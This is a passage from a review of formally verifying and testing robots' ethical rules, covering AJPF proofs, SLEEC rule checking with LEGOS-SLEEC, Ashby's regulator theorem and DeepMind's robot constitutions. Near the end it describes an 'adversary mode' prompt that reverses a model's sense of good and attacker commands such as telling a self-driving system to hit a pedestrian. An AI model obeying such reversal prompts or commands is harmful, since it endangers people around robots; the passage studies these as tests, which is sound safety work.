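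To study the engine itself, the researchers removed it from the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and used AJPF to assign each action any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. Each action has 2^4 = 16 possible combinations of outcomes, so four actions give 16^4 = 65,536 cases.

AJPF proved that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, it also predicts that every other action would do the same. AJPF also proved that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, it predicts that every other action would put the robot or the human in the hole or involve the human in a collision.

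The first theorem holds because a fall adds 10 to the human's total and a collision adds only 4, so any action without a fall would have had a lower total and displaced the selected one. The proof is mainly useful for ruling out coding mistakes. If somebody had reversed the comparison between totals, much as the extra minus sign did in the shell game, AJPF would have found a counterexample.

But the 65,536 cases do not cover every situation the engine might have to handle. In these cases, each outcome occurs at most once per action, whereas the engine is meant to add up the harm to all the humans present. Suppose one action would make the robot bump into three people and another would let one person fall into the hole. With severities of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, the three collisions total 12, so the engine would let the person fall. The theorem is therefore true of every case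 that AJPF examined, but not in general.

### A governor that follows Asimov's laws

The 2015 proof concerned a rewritten engine that had never controlled a robot. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues came closer to verifying the code that a robot runs. They wrote the decision-making part of an ethical layer in a restricted style of Python, used it to control a NAO humanoid, and built a translator that automatically converted the same code into a form AJPF could check. They tested the approach with Asimov's three laws because the laws are simple and well known, but did not recommend them for real robots.

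The layer's simulator estimates where each possible task would leave the human and the robot. The decision module then compares the tasks in pairs, first by how far the human would be from danger. If both tasks would keep the human far enough from danger, it compares how close each would bring the robot to where the human ordered it to go, and then how far each would keep the robot from danger. In one trial, the human ordered the robot to go to a dangerous object while walking towards the same object herself. The robot intercepted her before carrying out the order.

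Bremner and colleagues asked AJPF to prove three properties, one for each law:

- If the module picks a task that puts the human in significant danger, the alternative would have put her in greater danger.
- If it picks the task that leaves the robot further from where the human sent it, the alternative would have put the human in more danger.
- If it picks the task that is more dangerous for the robot, the alternative would have put the human in more danger or left the robot further from where she sent it.

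With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and AJPF proved each property in under a minute. With three tasks, the researchers stopped AJPF after a week. The run was slow because AJPF was trying every set of comparisons, including impossible ones in which task A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and C is safer than A. Even after the researchers added an assumption that ruled out these circles, the model had 1,708,076 states, and each proof took between 64 and 76 hours.

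When the researchers tried to prove with AJPF that the module always eventually picks a task, AJPF quickly found a counterexample in which the preferences form a circle, so no task is best and the module picks none. The proof succeeded once they excluded such circles. They argue informally that real distances cannot produce one, but the proof covers a working robot only while no circle occurs, and somebody would have to check that as the robot runs.

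The number of tasks is another weak point. Bremner and colleagues regard three as sufficient because the layer's planner generates three extra tasks when it predicts danger. In their trials, though, the module compared five tasks, those three plus the two it already had. Since the module compares tasks in pairs, a fault that appears only with five seems unlikely, but the AJPF check did not rule one out.

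### The aircraft that ranks landing sites

An ethical policy may have to rank more than three concerns. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulated uncrewed aircraft that normally follows plans written to obey the rules of the air. If it has no such plan left, or the plan isn't working, it requests alternatives from a route planner. The planner labels each alternative route with the ethical concerns it might violate, and every concern has a rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

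In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe landing site.

| Landing site | Concerns violated, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The aircraft compares the most serious violations first and moves down a rank only if there is a tie. The field with people is the worst choice because it is the only one with a rank 5 violation. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but landing among the power lines also violates a rank 3 concern, so the aircraft lands on the road.

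Dennis and Fisher describe a version with four landing sites, including an empty field where landing breaks no rule. A model checker tried every combination of available sites (16, counting the case with none). It confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only when no empty field was available, and would choose each worse site only when it had no better one. They regard this check as closer to validation, whereas the proofs about Asimov's laws were verification.

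In another of the 2013 scenarios, a second aircraft approaches head-on and keeps matching the uncrewed aircraft's attempts to avoid it. AJPF explored every order in which the avoidance plans might succeed or fail. It proved that whenever the chosen plan violated a concern, every untried plan violated one at least as serious. The model had only 54 states, and each property took 21 to 25 seconds to check.

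The policy is based only on whether a plan risks violating a concern, not on how likely the violation is. A plan with a remote chance of hitting a person therefore ranks as worse than one that will almost certainly destroy a power line.

### What the proofs take for granted

All of these proofs take the information the ethical layer receives as given. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), a later version of the aircraft study, says that the agent carries out the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner overlooks the people in a field and labels it empty, the aircraft will land there without violating anything the researchers proved. The physical experiments did not test perception either, because tracking cameras supplied the robots' positions and the experimenters told the robots where the danger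 was.

The simulator has to be right as well. Bremner and colleagues' simulator assumes that a person walks in a straight line to an object and stops if the robot comes within half a metre. A real person might step round the robot and carry on. Even with a second NAO playing the human, errors in the predicted walking times made the ethical robot arrive from the side instead of meeting the human on her path. It still succeeded because it kept replanning. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, and aim instead to show that it acts "for the right reasons".

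The proofs may therefore not reveal the kind of edit that spoiled the shell-game robot. AJPF treated the result of each comparison, such as "task 1 leaves the human safer than task 2", as an input that could take any value, and did not check the arithmetic that produces it. If an intruder reversed that arithmetic, the robot would prefer tasks that left people closer to danger, and all three proofs would remain valid. They would also remain valid if an intruder changed the distances that count as "good enough", which strongly affect the robot's behaviour. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for the robot's own safety could make it more inclined to protect itself.

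Finally, somebody must choose the priorities and write them down correctly. AJPF does not determine whether people should come before property, and the smart home that would not evacuate applied its principle correctly. Even experts make mistakes when writing down priorities. In one scenario from the 2013 aircraft study, an uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on a runway with a crewed aircraft ahead. The text ranks a collision with that aircraft as the most serious outcome, but the printed code lists the ranks in reverse. Under the study's ordering rule, the printed ranks would send the uncrewed aircraft into the crewed one. The researchers report that it turned left, so the mistake is probably only in the listing. Still, a proof that the aircraft always picks the best plan by its own ranking would succeed with either version.

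The property being checked can also contain a mistake. In Bremner and colleagues' manuscript, the formula for the third law applies when the alternative task would have left the human safer, but the English explanation beside it describes an alternative that would have left the robot safer. A module that puts the human first never passes over a task that is safer for the human, so the printed formula is automatically true, and a model checker would have reported success without testing anything about the robot's safety. This too is probably a misprint.

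### Recent work

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends writing a robot's high-level decisions in a language called GWENDOLEN. AJPF can check a GWENDOLEN program directly, so engineers don't need to translate it into a separate model as they did with the Python code. They do this before the robot runs, so the checking doesn't slow it down. The paper also suggests translating the logical properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they asked for. That might catch a formula that mentions the human where it should mention the robot.

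The 2015 engine judged an outcome equally bad in all circumstances. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, use a model in which each action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and query it with a model checker. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), their approach allows for changing surroundings and several agents, and they demonstrated it on an uncrewed aircraft. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, cover a wider range of norms. Their framework checks a set of rules for consistency, then verifies the agent against those rules.

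Learned behaviour is much harder to verify. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present algorithms for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. One checks whether an agent has the obligations its designers intended, and another modifies the agent's behaviour to meet them. They demonstrate the algorithms on toy grid worlds and on simplified models of neural networks, so a proof applies to the network itself only as far as the simplified model is accurate. *Formal Raising* proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

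Dennis and Fisher think that formally verifying purely learned ethics may be beyond current methods, which would leave engineers with only testing. They are more hopeful about systems that learn their rules from data but store them as explicit symbols, because existing model checkers can handle those. For example, a household robot might learn how its owner ranks privacy against safety, and engineers could then check that ranking the same way as the aircraft's.

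## Finding gaps and contradictions in the rules

The smart home that would not evacuate in a fire had a rule model that fit on one page, but its designers still did not foresee what it would do. Dennis and Fisher print a simplified version of the model, so readers can follow the program's reasoning.

The program has four pieces of causal knowledge. The lights are on if the house switches them on. People can see if the lights are on or it is day. They leave if the house starts an evacuation and they can see. They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

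When a fire starts at night, the house can switch on the lights, start an evacuation, do both or do neither. Only doing both gets people out, and its total value is 9, from −1 for the burning lights and +10 for people's safety. The program then tests this option against the principle of double effect, which it divides into five conditions:

1. The action itself is not bad.
2. None of its intended effects is bad.
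3. At least one of its intended effects is good.
4. No bad effect is the means to a good one.
5. The good effects outweigh the bad.

The option passes the fifth condition easily but fails the fourth, because the program classifies the lights as a bad means to safety. The program tests whether something is a means by computing what would have happened without it, and without the lights nobody could have seen to leave. People can see without the lights during the day, so a daytime test would not have revealed this problem.

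The printed model also fails two conditions that Dennis and Fisher do not discuss. It lists burning lights as an intended effect of switching them on, so one intended effect is bad. It also lists leaving the house as intended but gives the +10 to being safe, so no intended effect is good.

The system's designers could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards attaching the −1 to the resources that the lights consume instead of to the lights themselves. People would still get out if the lights consumed nothing, so the bad effect would become a by-product of the rescue instead of a means to it. The house would then pass the second and fourth conditions, though the printed model would still fail the third. This repair doesn't change the fire or anybody's values, so whether people get out depends on where a designer attaches the −1.

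Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to refute one argument for explicit rules, that a system is correct by construction if stakeholders can read its rules and sign them off. A resident could sensibly agree with every statement in the model, even translated into plain English, because the fault appears only when someone works out what the statements imply together.

Dennis and Fisher also check such systems against situations where the right answer is obvious. For example, they tried to verify that the smart home always evacuates its occupants in a fire, day or night, which anyone can agree to without having an opinion on double effect.

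### Rules with exceptions

Many rules for robots that work with people need exceptions, and each exception makes the combined effect of the rules harder to predict. SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, state exceptions in the form "when this happens, do that, unless...".

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes how people arrive at such rules. They start from broad principles, such as privacy and autonomy, go through the robot's capabilities to see where each principle matters, and write a basic rule for each place it does. Then they and outside experts look for situations where a basic rule would cause a new problem or clash with another rule. They add an exception or a further rule, and repeat until nobody raises a new concern.

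In one widely used example, a user tells a care robot to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless she is undressed. In that case it keeps them closed and tells her why, but if she is highly distressed, it opens them anyway.

Assadi and Inverardi point out in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) that "unless" is ambiguous in the curtain rule. Earlier formal versions of the rule treated it as "or", a standard reading in logic. Because the rule has two exceptions, "or" can be applied in two ways, which can give different results. Suppose the user is undressed but calm, and the robot keeps the curtains closed. The robot has obeyed the rule if it means "the curtains open, or she is undressed, or she is distressed", but has broken it if it means "the curtains open or she is undressed, and the curtains open or she is distressed".

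Assadi and Inverardi replace "unless" with a fixed sequence of tests. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. Otherwise, if she is not highly distressed, it keeps them closed. Otherwise, it opens them. *Runtime Enforcement* follows the same order. A later exception overrides the earlier ones, but it applies only if the conditions of all the earlier ones also hold. This doesn't change the outcome of the curtain rule, because the robot opens the curtains for a dressed user even if she isn't distressed.

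The robot also needs a definition of "undressed". Assadi and Inverardi let the user score types of clothing between 0 and 1 and set a threshold, 0.8 in their example. A blouse (0.4) and a skirt (0.5) add up to 0.9, so a woman wearing them counts as dressed, while one sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) add up to only 0.23. The robot estimates distress from her heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, with an allowance for age. A computer can apply such a rule, but each number in it could be wrong. If a fever raised the distress score enough, the robot would open the curtains while she was undressed, even though she was ill and not distressed.

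### Five faults that a computer can look for

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that looks for faults in a set of SLEEC rules without examining the robot or its program. The tool works out which possible histories the rules allow. A history is a timed sequence of events, together with what the robot measures at each moment.

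| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | No allowed history contains a situation in which the rule applies | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and must not open them within 40 minutes of a request |
| Situational conflict | In some situation that the robot can reach without breaking a rule, the rule applies and every possible continuation breaks a rule | A person on the floor refuses an emergency call while a smoke alarm sounds |
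| Redundancy | Removing the rule would not allow any new history | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, but other rules already make it signal at once and open them within 20 minutes of the signal |
| Over-restrictiveness | No allowed history achieves a stated purpose | The robot should stay with a person for 30 minutes after a fall, but it must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call |
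| Insufficiency | At least one allowed history contains a stated harm | The robot must open the curtains on request unless the user is underdressed, but no rule forbids it to open them when she is |

In the last example, the "unless" clause has no instruction attached, so it only cancels the duty to open the curtains. The robot has no duty to keep them closed, and it therefore obeys the rule even if it opens them while the user is underdressed.

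The tool can check for each fault, except situational conflict, by testing whether a certain set of histories is empty. The rules are too restrictive if no history they allow achieves the purpose, and insufficient if at least one history they allow contains the harm. To test whether a rule is redundant, the tool looks for a history that breaks it but obeys all the others. If there is none, the rule is redundant.

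The tool translates the rules and the question into formulas and gives them to a satisfiability checker, a program that searches for a history in which all the formulas are true. If the checker finds one, the tool shows it to the user. If none exists, the checker produces a proof, which the tool uses to highlight the clauses responsible.

Situational conflicts are harder to detect, because the checker has to find a history after which every possible future breaks a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC looks for moments when one rule requires an action by a deadline while another forbids it for all of the remaining time. Every conflict it finds this way is a real contradiction, but it misses what Feng and colleagues call transitive conflicts.

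### A person on the floor and a smoke alarm

The smoke alarm example comes from *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later version of the tool. An assistive robot must call the emergency services within 300 seconds if a smoke detector sounds. If it finds a person on the floor who does not agree to an emergency call, it must not make one.

Suppose the robot finds a woman on the floor, and she says she is fine and wants no ambulance. The robot does not call, and so far it has obeyed every rule. Then the smoke alarm sounds. The robot can now either call, which overrides her refusal, or let 300 seconds pass without calling, which breaks the fire rule.

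Someone who tested the rules one at a time would find no fault in either, because people can fall when there is no fire, and alarms can sound when nobody is on the floor.

The conflict also depends on timing. If her refusal blocked calls for only two minutes, the robot could wait and still call within the 300 seconds. The checker would then report no conflict, although few people would want a robot to wait two minutes while a smoke alarm sounds. So a rule set can be free of contradictions and still give bad guidance.

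An obvious repair is to let the robot ignore the refusal if a smoke alarm is sounding. She refused help for a fall, probably without knowing about a fire, and a fire may endanger the neighbours too. Giving the refusal priority, so that the robot never reports the fire, would also remove the contradiction. LEGOS-SLEEC would accept either repair, so somebody has to choose between them on ethical grounds.

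### What the checker found in 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine projects, including a robot that helps elderly people at home, a drone that looks for tree disease, a hospital triage system and a system that keeps drivers attentive. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams, with 15 to 39 rules per project. They reviewed the rules by hand and agreed on them before anyone ran the tool.

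The tool then found 68 faults that the teams accepted as real: 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency. The teams dismissed six other warnings of insufficiency as spurious. The tool found no vacuous conflicts. The analysis took less than 50 seconds per project on an ordinary laptop. The total is uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives 62 faults and Kolyakov and colleagues later reported 40 for 233 rules.

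The 20 conflicts are the best evidence that the tool is useful, because people with relevant expertise had just checked the same rules and missed them. Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the system measured, so a reviewer would have needed to think of the right combination to find it.

Finding the 38 cases of insufficiency depended more on the people, because LEGOS-SLEEC can check whether the rules prevent a harm only after someone has described it. The teams sometimes had to debate whether a described behaviour was harmful, such as letting patients disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. Similarly, a checker of this kind could have found that the smart home failed to evacuate, but only if somebody had first written down that it should.

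The teams usually fixed a fault by adding a rule (60% of changes) or refining one (23%). One fault was too complex to resolve during the session. Everyone who wrote the rules was a co-author of the paper, although none of them had developed the tool. The researchers did not plant known faults in the rules, so the study cannot show what proportion of faults the tool misses.

The first version's warnings listed the value of every measurement at every moment, most of them irrelevant, and a misspelt name could leave users unsure what had gone wrong. Kolyakov and colleagues limited the warnings to relevant measurements and added autocomplete for names. They then tested both versions with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. All four worked faster with the new version, though on different rule sets, which may explain part of the difference.

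The order of repairs matters because contradictions can hide other faults. Suppose one rule requires the robot to greet every visitor and another forbids it. Then no history that includes a visitor can obey the rules, so the checker will report that the rules prevent every harm involving visitors. Any third rule about visitors will seem redundant for the same reason. Users of LEGOS-SLEEC should therefore fix vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts, then missing or excessive restrictions, and finally redundancies.

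### What language models add

The tool found no vacuous conflicts in the nine projects partly because it treats event names as arbitrary labels. Suppose one rule requires a robot to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a low-battery warning. The tool would miss this contradiction, which is obvious to a person, because it treats the two actions as unrelated.

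In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), Feng, Marsso and colleagues used GPT-4 to supply the missing common sense. They gave it the names used in each rule set and asked about relations between them, such as which pairs contradicted each other and which always happened in a certain order. A second program discarded answers that were logically inconsistent with one another. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist then judged the remaining 103 relations and accepted 53 by majority vote. With those 53 added, the checker found 13 new faults in the same nine projects, of which six were vacuous conflicts and seven were redundancies. Five of the six conflicts were in the rules for the triage system.

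About half of the model's suggestions were wrong, so a person had to check them, which took between 4 and 30 minutes per project. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. However, the logical filter cannot catch a false relation that is consistent with all the others.

The same paper describes an experiment on how people write rules. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote rules for a medical phone app in whatever way they liked, and produced 19 with no conflicts. A lawyer and a doctor wrote rules for a robot that supports people with dementia by going systematically through everything the robot could do. They produced 57 rules, with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies that they had not found by hand. The pairs then swapped projects and used both the systematic method and the checker. They wrote 28 rules for the app and 26 for the robot and removed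 all the faults within three rounds, but they needed at least twice as long. With two pairs and two products, the figures are only suggestive, but they fit the simple explanation that a short list of rules may be free of contradictions because it leaves so much out.

Language models can also help people repair the rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that works with an older checker, SLEECVAL. SLEECVAL reports a conflict as a string of event names and clock ticks that few lawyers could interpret. The tool passes this output to a language model, which describes the situation in ordinary language, names the conflicting rules and suggests two ways to resolve the conflict.

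They tested it on two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair four faulty rules with the model's help, and later 25 minutes to repair four rules from another project without it. Both groups repaired all four rules with the model, one in 12 and a half minutes and the other in the full 25, but only two without it before time ran out. The participants found the explanations helpful, although some of the suggested rules contained syntax errors.

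The experiment counted a rule as repaired once the checker stopped reporting a problem. This is a weak test because deleting a rule has the same effect, and the model may suggest deletion as a repair. In the smoke alarm case, a group could have scored full marks by deleting the duty to report fires. None of these studies has measured whether repairs suggested by a language model make the rules ethically better.

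### Expert review of a care robot's rules

*Runtime Enforcement* relied on people for this kind of judgement. Its rules are for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that leads patients with diabetes through exercises and helps them keep to a diet. The researchers drafted the rules and then interviewed four experts one at a time. For each rule, they asked whether it would prevent or reduce unethical behaviour, whether it was linked to the right principles, and whether it was correctly labelled as social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. Finally, they asked whether any rules were missing. They revised the rules between interviews in response to the experts' criticism.

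The final set has nine rules, and the reviewers had a hand in several of them:

- The rule for starting a training session originally ended with an exception for physical discomfort. After the first expert's criticism, the exception dealt with a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. The robot now asks for permission to keep the door open.
- The third expert proposed two further rules to follow up the patient's answer. If she agrees, the session starts with the door open. If she refuses, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse, and the session does not start. The fourth expert adjusted these rules to avoid inconsistencies.
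- The first expert helped to add a rule for a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising. The robot encourages her, unless she has said that she prefers to exercise in silence.

The experts did not always agree. One rule forbids the robot to share a patient's data without her consent. Two experts thought this rule protected her autonomy, while a third saw it only as a legal requirement. The researchers sided with the third expert. Their choice changed only the rule's label, not what the robot does, but labels could matter later if somebody uses them to decide which rule takes priority when two conflict.

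The last expert suggested only minor changes, which the team takes as a sign that the rules had stabilised. But all four experts were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, and the team chose them partly for convenience. No patient, nurse or diabetes specialist took part in the interviews.

A nurse might have questioned the mealtime rule. If the patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds her. If she is asleep, it instead wakes her gently, but if she is in the dreaming (REM) stage of sleep, it lets her sleep and informs a nurse. If she is also at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts the nurse. Each exception applies only if the earlier conditions hold, so the robot acts on the risk of low blood sugar only when the patient is in REM sleep. If she is awake and at the same risk, it only reminds her to eat.

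The rule for exercise sessions has a similar gap. When a patient has physical problems, the robot suspends the session and calls a nurse only if she has also done fewer repetitions than expected and has already received encouragement. A patient who hurts her knee on the last repetition gets the next exercise a minute later. The researchers chose the order of these checks deliberately, so that the robot would not mistake low motivation for injury, and they leave severe problems to the robot's other software. They give no such reason for the order of the checks in the mealtime rule.

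LEGOS-SLEEC could expose either gap, but only if someone first described the harm, for example that a patient is at risk of low blood sugar and no nurse is alerted. The reviewers could have thought of the harm, but they would have had to trace the exceptions in the right order. Software that enforces the rules while the robot runs would reproduce the gap.

### Ashby's 27 questions

Mick Ashby proposes a broader kind of inspection in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020). His model is a public health inspection, in which an inspector goes through a restaurant's kitchen hygiene, food storage and so on, and reports what needs to improve. Ashby's "ethical regulator theorem" applies the idea to anything that controls something else, including robots, companies and courts. It claims that nine properties are necessary and sufficient for such a system to be effective and ethical:

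1. Purpose: it has goals in a clear order of priority.
2. Truth: it has reliable information about the past and present.
3. Variety: it has enough possible actions for the situations it may meet.
4. Predictability: it can foresee the effects of its actions.
5. Intelligence: it can choose the best action.
6. Influence: its actions affect the thing it controls.
7. Ethics: it has rules in a clear order of priority.
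8. Integrity: it resists tampering.
9. Transparency: others can prove afterwards that it acted ethically.

The first six properties are enough for a system that only needs to be effective. For each of the nine, evaluators ask how the system could fail or be subverted in that respect, how its makers could improve it, and whether it is adequate, for a total of 27 questions. If the system or any significant part of it falls short on even one property, the evaluators class it as ethically inadequate and recommend improvements.

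Ashby's questions cover faults that a rule checker does not detect. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's simulated robot let one human fall into the hole because it looked only one action ahead, not because its rules were wrong. An evaluator who asked how the robot's predictions could fail might have noticed this before anyone ran the simulation. LEGOS-SLEEC can establish that a particular contradiction exists, but Ashby's questions only suggest where to look, and two teams that work through them may come up with different answers.

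Ashby's proof does not justify the word "theorem". To show that each property is necessary, he asks readers to cover it on a diagram with a thumb and consider whether a system could be effective or ethical without it. To show that the nine properties are sufficient, he says he has considered many systems and found none that needed a tenth. He accepts that one counterexample would refute the claim, but says he would then add the missing property and assert the claim again. Because he can always extend the list, his claim is little evidence that the present list is complete. The nine properties are better treated as a checklist drawn from experience and judged by whether they help evaluators find faults.

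More seriously, Ashby acknowledges that the theorem "cannot be used to certify that an ethical schema is ethical", where a schema is the set of laws and rules the system follows. He treats ethical behaviour as obedience to the rules of a particular society, and he accepts that a law-abiding machine might obey unjust laws such as those of Nazi Germany, which he considers a political problem. So a system could pass all 27 questions and still have bad rules, and his "ethically adequate" does not mean that the rules give acceptable guidance.

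Ashby thinks that robots should not have to resolve dilemmas. Lawmakers would settle each one in advance and turn it into a simple rule, which an official body would issue in a signed module. Where modules conflict, a fixed order of priority would decide between them. Feng and colleagues found 20 conflicts in rules that experts had already agreed on, which suggests that lawmakers would miss many too. A fixed order would always produce an answer, but it could be a bad one. If medical consent ranked above fire safety, for example, the robot with the woman on the floor would not call anyone even though the smoke alarm was ringing.

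## Testing natural-language rules for robots controlled by AI models

Until recently, an engineer would have had to translate any rule from Ashby's lawmakers into code before a robot could apply it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) cites roboticists who said in 2009 that they did not build Asimov's three laws into robots because "they are in English". A developer can now paste the laws into a language model's prompt, the text it receives with each request, and the model will try to apply them.

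Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a list of rules used in this way a robot constitution. A nurse or a lawyer can read one without training in logic. But the tools used to find contradictions in SLEEC rules and prove theorems about ethical layers cannot show what a model will do with one.

### How a language model moves a robot

Anthropic distinguishes four ways a model can control a robot. In direct control, the model chooses forces or torques at every step. In programmatic control, it writes a Python program that reads the sensors and picks the actions. In policy control, it sends commands, often in ordinary language, to a separate controller that has already learned to move. In the fourth, the model trains a controller and then uses it.

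Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, is closest to policy control. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gives the example of asking a humanoid robot to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the steps and uses the video feed to check whether each one succeeds. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain that developers can attach any vision-language-action model, or a navigation program, as a tool for ER 2 to call.

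A developer can write a safety rule into the reasoning model's prompt, such as "don't pick up objects heavier than 20kg", an example from *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026). The developer can also teach the rule in training, but the model then contains no written version of it that anyone can inspect. According to the technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind gave its reasoning models extra training on questions about whether actions were safe.

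Model checking is little help in either case. A robot with the 20-kilogram rule in its prompt has no line of code that compares a weight with 20. Whether the robot obeys depends on how a neural network responds to the rule together with a camera image, and the possible images are practically unlimited. Engineers can still verify ordinary software beneath the models, such as the collision avoidance that *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists among its layers of safety, but they have to rely on tests for the rules.

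### Writing rules from imagined accidents

Sermanet and colleagues doubted that a few abstract laws could cover all the particular ways a household robot might do harm, so they generated rules from particular scenes:

1. They took a picture from videos that robots, and people wearing cameras, had recorded during everyday tasks. Nothing in the picture was dangerous.
2. They asked a vision-language model to suggest a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change.
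3. They asked the vision-language model to imagine several jobs for a robot in the new scene. For each job, it wrote good, neutral and bad instructions, along with rules to prevent the bad ones.

The same action can be right in one job and wrong in another. A demolition robot might reasonably use a chainsaw to cut off a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the table should not. One of the resulting rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

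The method can also start from injury reports. About 100 US hospitals send a national database short descriptions of accidents, such as one in which a 32-year-old man stepped on a nail. Sermanet and colleagues used cases from 2023 to write test questions, but in their experiments they generated all the constitutions from the pictures. The injury questions therefore also tested whether the rules helped with hazards from a different source.

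This process produces thousands of rules, many of them nearly identical. A merging program is meant to add a rule to the constitution only if the constitution does not already cover it and the rule introduces no ethical conflict, but it does not do this reliably. One of the merged constitutions requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions" and also not to hesitate to activate emergency systems when a situation becomes unsafe. A robot that finds someone unconscious in a room full of smoke cannot obey both rules. LEGOS-SLEEC checks for this kind of contradiction, but somebody would first have to translate the rules into its formal language.

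Another program uses a language model to amend the rules. The model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to deal with it, and repeats this until it finds no more problems. For example, a robot surgeon that strictly obeyed Asimov's first law might refuse to perform a life-saving operation, because cutting a patient injures her. The amended law tells the robot to minimise harm instead. That permits the operation, but it might also permit injuring one person to spare several others, and somebody should decide deliberately whether to allow that. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before using it, and they intend their own only for research.

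### What the constitutions scored

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to compare constitutions. A typical question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and gives an instruction. People voted on whether the instruction was undesirable. The model has to determine whether the instruction violates its constitution or, if it has none, whether the instruction is undesirable. The score, which Sermanet and colleagues call alignment, is the percentage of the model's answers that match the people's.

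The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro throughout and ran each test in two modes. In normal mode, the model simply answered. In adversary mode, they told the model in the prompt that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still strictly follow any constitution. They ranked 339 constitutions by the average of the two scores. The table shows a selection.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
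|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

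The paper's headline figure is the 84.3% in the last row. It is almost 26 points above the average without a constitution, but about 24 of those points come from adversary mode. In that mode, the model without a constitution was ordered to call good things bad and had no other instructions, so its low score mostly shows that it followed the order. The test is also easier than a real attack because it includes a reminder to respect the constitution, which few attackers would give.

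In normal mode, the lead was only 4.1 points. The comparison is also imperfect, because Sermanet and colleagues concede that the question about desirability is more ambiguous than the one about violations. Luck probably contributed to the winning score too, since the winner was the best of 339 constitutions. The evidence that constitutions improve the judgement of a model nobody has tampered with is therefore modest. The 32 generated rules did worse than no constitution until the amending program revised them.

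Amendment raised the average for the 32 rules by about 12 points but lowered it for Asimov's laws by about 7. The two-line "Good Person" constitution had the best normal score in the table but a poor adversary score, because it relies on the model's own idea of goodness. Long, specific rules held up better when the prompt reversed that idea. "Do not exit the fenced area", for instance, means the same to a model whatever it has been told about good and evil.

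The winning constitution is about as long as a short novel. Reviewers who missed conflicts in short sets of SLEEC rules would be unlikely to find any conflicts in it, and a robot would have to process all of it for each decision. The paper suggests a constitution of about 17,000 characters as a compromise, which averaged 81.7%.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested constitutions on seven commands that attackers had obtained from a self-driving system, such as one to hit a pedestrian. A second model judged whether each command violated the constitution it was given. Several constitutions led it to flag all seven. A model with no constitution also flagged all seven when its prompt included instructions to reason step by step and a warning that the situation was real. All seven commands were dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100%.

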